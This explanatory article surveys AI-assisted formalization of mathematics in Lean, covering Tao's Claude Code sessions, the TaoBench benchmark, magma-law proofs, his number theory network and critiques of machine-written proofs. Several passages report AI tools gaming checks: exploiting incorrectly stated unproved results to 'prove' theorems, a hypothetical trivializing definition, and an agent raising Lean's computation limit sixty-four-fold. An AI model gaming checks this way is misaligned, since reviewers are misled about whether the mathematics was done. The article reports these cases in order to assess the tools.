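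Other users gave Claude Code far more freedom. Thomas Kahle (2026), a mathematician at the University of Magdeburg, replied to Tao on 10 March that one could be "much less hands-on". He had given the agent one of his old papers and intervened very little. After two weeks it had finished one theorem, about Gröbner bases (sets of polynomials chosen to make calculations with a system of equations easier), and had started on another. Kahle could do other things for most of those two weeks, whereas Tao sat at the computer throughout his 25 minutes. The better approach depends on whether the mathematician needs to save attention or finish quickly.

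Practice soon moved further towards Kahle's way of working. On 21 June Tao reported that AI was completing almost every formalization task in one of his number theory projects within hours, according to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026). A few weeks earlier, volunteers had needed weeks to claim and finish such tasks. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of Claude agents formalized that theorem in 11 days. Tao's advice to split up the work may still hold, since the agents also worked through a series of smaller theorems, but by then software could manage much of the splitting.

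### Using Claude to check Mathlib style

In the earlier recordings, AI helped to write proofs. *Golfing and stylistically aligning a proof using Claude Code*, from May 2026, reverses the roles. Tao borrows the terms "blue team" for whoever creates something, such as a Lean proof, and "red team" for whoever checks that it is correct and meets any other requirements. He considers it safe to use AI for blue team tasks as long as the checking can keep up, and for Lean code the type checker provides the minimum check. He thinks AI is even better suited to the red team, where it looks for faults in what a person has written. It can also propose changes, but someone has to supervise it.

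The material was a new piece of library code. At a workshop at ICERM, a mathematics institute at Brown University, the week before, Tao's group had set out to add the Riemann–Stieltjes integral to Mathlib. The ordinary Riemann integral of *f* is a limit of sums in which each value of *f* is multiplied by the width of a small interval. The Stieltjes version multiplies it by the change in a second function *g* instead:

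$$\sum_i f(t_i)\,\bigl(g(x_{i+1}) - g(x_i)\bigr)$$

If *g* jumps by 1 at every whole number and is constant in between, the integral of a continuous *f* against *g* becomes a sum of the values of *f* at whole numbers, which is one reason number theorists like this kind of integral. Mathlib already had a very general "box integral" and could integrate against an increasing *g*, but number theorists often need a *g* with complex values. The group followed four or five pages in the appendix of a textbook by Montgomery and Vaughan and produced thousands of lines of Lean, most of them written by people. The book assumes that one can list the pieces of a divided interval from left to right, and proving this took hundreds of lines.

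Mathlib's reviewers expect more than a proof that compiles. Two weeks before the recording, Tao had submitted his first contribution, about 300 lines meant as a modest trial, and received hundreds of comments. Some concerned the mathematics, but many were about the library's style guide, which covers matters such as spacing, line length and proof layout. A separate guide covers names. Tao thought the rules looked baroque at first but found them useful, because anyone who knows the naming scheme can guess what an unfamiliar lemma states. Getting everything right the first time is practically impossible for a newcomer, and he did not want to spend his time checking white space.

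He therefore had Claude Code turn the style guide into a checklist, with short scripts for the mechanical rules, and went through one file a few hundred lines at a time. An earlier pass had found a lemma name ending in `.def` instead of `_def`, the Mathlib convention. The `.def` ending causes trouble because `def` is a reserved word in Lean. In the recording, the agent found an extra blank line and an unnecessary instruction telling a tactic to act on the goal, which it does by default. It also pointed out several uses of `convert`, a tactic that had often helped Tao when he was stuck in 2025 but is discouraged in Mathlib where more stable alternatives exist. Tao had already tried to replace it here and found it difficult, and the agent recommended leaving it alone.

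Claude originally wrote part of the file. Tao had written a few simple lemmas about operations such as addition and negation, and asked Claude for the next 40 or 50 in the same style. All of them passed Lean's check, but they repeated the same declarations, and some proofs contained a step that replaced *x* with *x*. Tao cleaned this up before the recording. Lean's check doesn't catch this kind of fault, so a person or another program has to act as the red team.

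Tao was more curious about one of his own proofs, which he disliked. It shows that the integral from *a* to *c* is the sum of the integrals from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c*, whatever order the three points come in. After handling the cases where two points coincide, he had compared each pair of points, which gives eight combinations. Two are impossible, and he had proved the other six separately. Like Tao, the agent considered using the symmetry between the cases, but it concluded that the result would be either no shorter or harder to understand. It left the six cases in place and added a comment explaining them.

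The agent did try to merge two lines of a nearby proof into one. Lean rejected the new line because the lemma it used expects several arguments and the agent had supplied only one, the fact that *a* is less than *b*. Tao could see that a few placeholders would fix the error, but the agent abandoned the edit and returned to something close to the original. Tao did not mind, and the failed edit did no damage because Lean had caught the problem at once.

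The failure led to the most useful suggestion of the session. The agent keeps notes on mistakes it has made in the project, and while updating them it proposed making the troublesome arguments implicit, so that Lean would infer them from context. Roughly, a line that used to read `of_lt B f g h` would become `of_lt h`. Tao liked the idea and told it to go ahead. The change caused errors across the file because every use of the lemmas still included the old arguments. After the agent deleted them, Lean sometimes had too little information to infer the missing arguments, and in one place the code became longer because the endpoints had to be written out. But one three-line proof became much simpler because the lemmas, used together, gave Lean enough context to infer what was missing.

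The agent then moved on to the other files that used these lemmas. One failed for an unrelated reason, which Tao traced to an earlier change he had made and never tested there. The agent skipped that file and later offered to repair it, but Tao preferred to do it by hand and stopped recording with the refactor unfinished. He gave no figure for the time saved. Mathlib's reviewers had not yet seen the code, so the recording does not show whether the audit would spare him many of their comments.

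## Tests by others and experience in larger projects

Each of Tao's recordings follows one person through one proof, with no matching attempt under different conditions. Taylor, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the companion to make a more controlled comparison. In *TAOBENCH*, they paired each of 150 exercises from the companion with a version written in Mathlib's own definitions. They suspected that AI provers, which are trained mostly on Mathlib-style code, would perform poorly with unfamiliar definitions. Research mathematicians often need such definitions because Mathlib doesn't yet have suitable ones.

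### The companion as a benchmark

To prepare Tao's version of each exercise, an AI agent copied the definitions needed for the statement from the companion, then corrected the file until Lean accepted it. The agent had to copy the definitions exactly. If it only had to make the file compile, it could, for example, define "is a Cauchy sequence" as `True`, which would make every sequence Cauchy and the exercise trivial.

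GPT-5.1 then rewrote each statement in Mathlib's terms. Only about 60% of its early attempts were valid Lean, but this rose to about 90% when it could look up Mathlib's documentation. In a second check, GPT-5.1 compared the meaning of the two versions and rejected 154 attempts, about twice the number of compilation errors. People who knew both Lean and the material then corrected faults, often subtle ones, in 33 translations. The paper's appendix lists only 11 corrections by the three judges, followed by another round with GPT-5 Pro, so the 33 may cover both rounds. The judges rated a further 31 pairs as nearly equivalent because the idea and proof strategy match but the statements differ slightly.

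The table gives the number of problems, out of 150, that each model solved at least once in the attempts allowed.

| Model | Attempts per problem | Tao's definitions | Mathlib's definitions | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 74 | 109 | 23 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 56 | 106 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 62 | 104 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, without written reasoning | 128 | 57 | 82 | 17 |
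| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 33 | 75 | 28 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 78 | 97 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 69 | 91 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 71 | 105 | 23 |

The first five rows show language models trained specifically to write Lean proofs. The best of them, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, solved 73% of the Mathlib versions and 49% of Tao's. Taylor and colleagues give the average drop for these five as "roughly 26%", meaning percentage points. The average fell from 63% to 38%, so the provers solved about two-fifths fewer of Tao's versions than of the Mathlib ones. The solve rates of the general models in the last three rows fell less. GPT-5.1 went from 65% to 52%, and it solved more of Tao's versions than any specialized prover despite having a sixteenth as many attempts.

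It is less clear that unfamiliar definitions caused the drop. On the 35 problems where Tao's version needs no added definitions in the prompt, the specialized provers did about equally well in both forms (67% and 68%). On the 34 where it needs ten or more, they solved 6% of Tao's versions and 53% of the Mathlib ones. But added definitions also make the prompt longer, and the Mathlib prompts contain none, so prompt length could also explain the drop. Separating the two explanations would require a further test, such as padding the Mathlib prompts with irrelevant definitions. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B still benefited from the added definitions, solving 74 of Tao's versions with them and 46 without.

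A third possible explanation for part of the drop is that Tao's version required extra work, which would have slowed a person down too. One exercise concerns backwards induction: if *P*(*m* + 1) implies *P*(*m*) for every *m*, and *P*(*n*) is true, then *P*(*m*) is true for every *m* up to *n*. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved the Mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts and Tao's version in none. The prompt for Tao's version defines the natural numbers, addition and order, but leaves out the theorems about them from earlier in the companion, so the prover had to prove whatever it needed first. A reader who reaches this exercise can use those theorems, and a prover working in Mathlib can use the library's equivalents.

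The size of the drop also depends on the choice of exercises. Of the 150 problems, 64 are in set theory, where Tao's definitions differ most from Mathlib's. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 35 fewer problems in Tao's form than in Mathlib's, and set theory accounts for 27 of that difference. Results on the integers and rationals were equal for the two forms, and the models did slightly better with Tao's definitions on continuous functions. Tao states limits there with the textbook's ε and δ, whereas Mathlib uses filters, a more abstract way of describing "close to a point".

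All these models date from 2025, and each had to write a complete proof in one go. None of those with published chapter scores solved more than 4 of the 12 problems from Chapter 6 in Tao's form. In February 2026 Kirov's agents finished three sections of that chapter in a weekend. They could read the earlier lemmas, run Lean and ask Kirov for help, so the comparison doesn't show how much the models themselves improved. It does suggest that the TaoBench scores are a poor guide to what a coding agent can now do with the companion.

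### From law 650 to law 448

The magma problem that Tao had recorded himself formalizing turned out to be easy for many tools. On 16 May 2025 Tao (2025), in *A (semi)-autoformalization challenge*, asked for new proofs of a harder implication from the same project. Law 650 is

$$x = x \diamond (y \diamond ((z \diamond x) \diamond y))$$

and law 448 is

$$x = x \diamond (y \diamond (z \diamond (x \diamond z)))$$

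Vampire, the conventional prover, had taken 3.6 seconds on this problem, over a thousand times as long as on the first. Tao posted Vampire's proof in Lean as 66 intermediate steps, each with a `sorry` in place of its proof, and invited people to try their tools on them.

The tactic `canonical` filled the first three gaps and then kept timing out, apparently because it had too many earlier facts to search through. David Renshaw tried the Lean tactic `grind`, which was experimental at the time, and filled all but one of the gaps within an hour. Avigad filled all 66 with Duper the same day and shortened the proof somewhat, so no language model was needed to fill them.

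Finding a proof that people could follow took longer. Michael Kinyon started again with Prover9, another conventional prover, and got a 27-step proof. Le Floch used several Prover9 runs as a guide. He spent about six hours reaching a working Lean proof, then five and a half cleaning it up and two writing a three-page explanation. Both proved that *x* ◇ *y* = *x* for all *x* and *y*, which immediately implies law 448.

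Le Floch's abbreviations make the argument much easier to read. If *f*(*x*, *y*) stands for *x* ◇ (*y* ◇ *x*), law 650 becomes *x* ◇ *f*(*y*, *z* ◇ *x*) = *x*. Now let *X* be *f*(*x*, *y* ◇ *w*). The shortened law gives *w* ◇ *X* = *w*, and applying law 650 to *X* itself gives

$$X = X \diamond (z \diamond ((w \diamond X) \diamond z)) = X \diamond (z \diamond (w \diamond z)) = X \diamond f(z, w)$$

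This is one of the identities in his first lemma. Adam Kurkiewicz gave the explanation to Claude Opus 4 and pasted Lean's error messages back to it. Claude formalized that lemma after several rounds, but then Kurkiewicz ran out of credit.

In January 2026 Lydia Kondylidou, Marijn Heule and Jasmin Blanchette returned to the problem with a tool that shortens such proofs automatically. It cut the 66 steps to 21. Le Floch thought the result was about as long as his own proof and called it "clearly a win for automation", though he found his version more readable because its expressions were shorter.

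Jason Rute, another participant, pointed out that conventional provers have always been good at problems like this one, which need little background theory. Tao agreed and added that nobody had to search a library for lemmas. Most formalization requires such searches, so these results are weak evidence of how the same tools would handle a textbook or a research paper.

### Tao's forecast and the number theory network

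In July 2025, Tao predicted that formalization would become noticeably faster within about a year. The formalization of *Analysis II* by Zichen Wang and others is evidence for or against this prediction only if we know how long it took and how much of it AI wrote. Tao's next large project is a better test.

Number theorists often prove that an error is small without working out how small. To prove a result about all numbers, and not just very large ones, they need actual constants. A typical bound concerns *θ*(*x*), the sum of the logarithms of all primes up to *x*:

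$$|\theta(x) - x| \le 5.9651 \times 10^{-7}\, x \quad \text{for } x \ge e^{30}$$

Papers in this area use one another's constants, and IPAM's *Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory network* explains that a single arithmetic error can affect every later bound. Tao started the network in 2025 to formalize many of these papers together. He hopes AI will eventually be able to take an improved constant in one paper and update the others within hours or days, much as a spreadsheet updates cells that depend on a changed value.

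By June 2026, AI was finishing almost every task in this project within hours. Volunteers had previously needed weeks, but that included the wait for someone to claim a task. They could also work quickly. In January, Tao (2026) welcomed "an immense amount of progress in just over 24 hours" from contributors in *Explicit estimates, outstanding tasks v2*, and one part of the project was already nearly done. Comparing weeks with hours therefore overstates how much faster the work itself became. Even so, less than a year after the forecast, AI had cleared a queue of tasks that depended on scarce volunteers, and Tao seems to have been right about this kind of work.

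Tools still differed a great deal in what they could formalize. *LeanMarathon* (2026), also from June, describes a system of several agents that formalized two recent number theory papers. Aristotle, a commercial Lean agent, had failed to formalize either paper after tens of hours.

Speed also brought a new kind of error. The network states many results from the literature without proof, leaving the proofs to be filled in later. In his May 2026 slides, *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network*, Tao reports that AI tools often exploited such statements when they were formalized incorrectly. A tool can use a false statement to "prove" its assigned theorem without doing the mathematics. Lean's warning about `sorry` is little help because the project uses unproved statements on purpose. Reviewers usually noticed that a proof was suspiciously short or easy, but in a few cases they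 found the fault only when later, difficult results also became mysteriously easy. The same tools were good at finding counterexamples to badly stated results, but searches of the whole repository still missed some of the faulty statements.

The formalization also exposed errors in the literature. Many published tables were wrong in the last digit because they were computed with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers at each step. Contributors now weaken each bound by a small safety margin, such as a factor of 1.01, so that a rounding error doesn't invalidate the results that depend on that bound.

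Tao was less pleased with the proofs themselves. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* cites his June post, in which he said that they ran hundreds of lines longer than human ones, repeated code and were often at the wrong level of generality. Reading and organizing them had become the bottleneck. Matthew Ballard had already remarked on length in September 2025, writing "Those are some monster proof bodies" after Poiroux (2025), in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, announced a machine-written proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem.

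Tao's slides give a scale for judging such work. A "bare proof" shows only that a theorem is true or that someone can formalize it. "Prototype-level" code, such as the network's, is loosely organized so that people can change it quickly. "Publication-level" code is carefully edited for a particular application, and "canonical-level" code, such as Mathlib, is built for others to reuse and maintain. Some of the network's results have moved up this scale, including its version of Chebyshev's theorems, which estimate how many primes there are up to a given number. That version is now in Mathlib.

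### Why a checked proof can be hard to reuse

In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) examined what separates a bare proof from library code. They had Claude Code formalize Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result in algebraic geometry. They wrote the Lean statement by hand, using only Mathlib's definitions, and supplied a textbook proof. The agent completed a proof of about 5,000 lines in nine active days. One of the two, an expert in Lean and Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing the proof as library code.

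The overall argument was sound, but the reviewer thought only one of the agent's 62 new definitions was done properly. Another definition gave a new name to the statement that *n* is less than the dimension of a space, which Mathlib can already express as a simple inequality. The new name adds clutter and can also make proofs harder, because tactics work from the form of a goal and may not detect the inequality behind the name. Some theorems were also too weak. The agent sometimes proved only that if *x* is 0 then *y* is 0, which was enough for the next step, when a more useful lemma would say *x* = *y*. Anyone who later needs the full equation has to prove it separately.

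Some proofs also took a lot of computation to check. Lean limits how much computation a proof can use, and the agent had been raising that limit, at one point to 64 times the default. When one of the researchers told it to restore the default, the number of unfinished proofs rose from 3 to 24. The agent recovered mostly by splitting large proofs into smaller lemmas.

The agents then spent two weeks responding to the review. They made nearly every specific change the reviewer had asked for, even when it affected much of the code, but they rarely found similar faults unprompted, and their definitions hardly improved. When asked to build a general set of lemmas about cohomology, an algebraic tool that the theorem uses, they instead added a lemma whenever a later proof needed one, which produced a file of almost 800 lines. These results come from one theorem and were judged by one of the people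 running the experiment, but they match Tao's experience with the Mathlib style audit, where the agent did well on local faults but did not change his six-case proof.

Automated proofs can also be hard for readers to follow. *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) includes a proof that an AI system, AxiomProver, found and wrote in Lean. Turning the code into a readable paper took far more than reformatting. An automated proof spells out every minor step and tends to follow whichever lemmas the library makes convenient, so the main idea can be hard to find. Having AI write an explanation may not solve this. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that such texts dwell on trivial steps and pass quickly over the interesting ones. Readers of a human proof can often tell where the difficulty lies from an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and polishing can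 remove these clues.

The machine-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in September 2026, raises these issues on a much larger scale. Anthropic reports that Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, over five times the size of Mathlib, and proved about 30,000 theorems. That is more than 400 lines per theorem, compared with about eight in Mathlib. The comparison is crude, since the total includes boilerplate and the theorems differ, but it gives some idea of how much a reader would face. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after the researchers gave them a shared map of which theorems depended on which, with a plain-language description of each. A separate program confirmed that the final statement of the theorem matched Mathlib's.

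Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, told Anthropic that such code was now "robust enough to be built upon". A month later, he and six other Lean experts wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that the Fermat code probably has little ongoing value. The two judgments are compatible, since the agents did build thousands of theorems on top of earlier ones, but that doesn't mean people will want to use them. Buzzard is continuing with his own formalization of a more modern proof.

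Avigad and colleagues were responding to calls to formalize all of mathematics as quickly as possible. They support the goal and use AI themselves, but they think a poor formalization of known results is worse than none. Their best evidence comes from sphere packing, where Math Inc. used AI to overtake a human project in February 2026. The original team tried to clean up the generated code for the 8-dimensional case, then found it easier to discard it and start again with AI's help. They also fear that a rushed effort would waste millions of dollars and discourage people from doing the work well. That is a prediction, but it may be harder to get funding or credit for formalizing a theorem properly once a machine has "done" it, even though nobody has to use a bad library.

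The disagreement is partly about what a formal proof is for. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that mathematics aims at understanding, and that people who lack it cannot work out which answers they need. By that standard, a formal proof with no explanation adds little if nobody doubted the theorem. It is worth more when the result is new. Avigad and colleagues accept that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution left little doubt that the result was correct, although they found most of the written proof incomprehensible.
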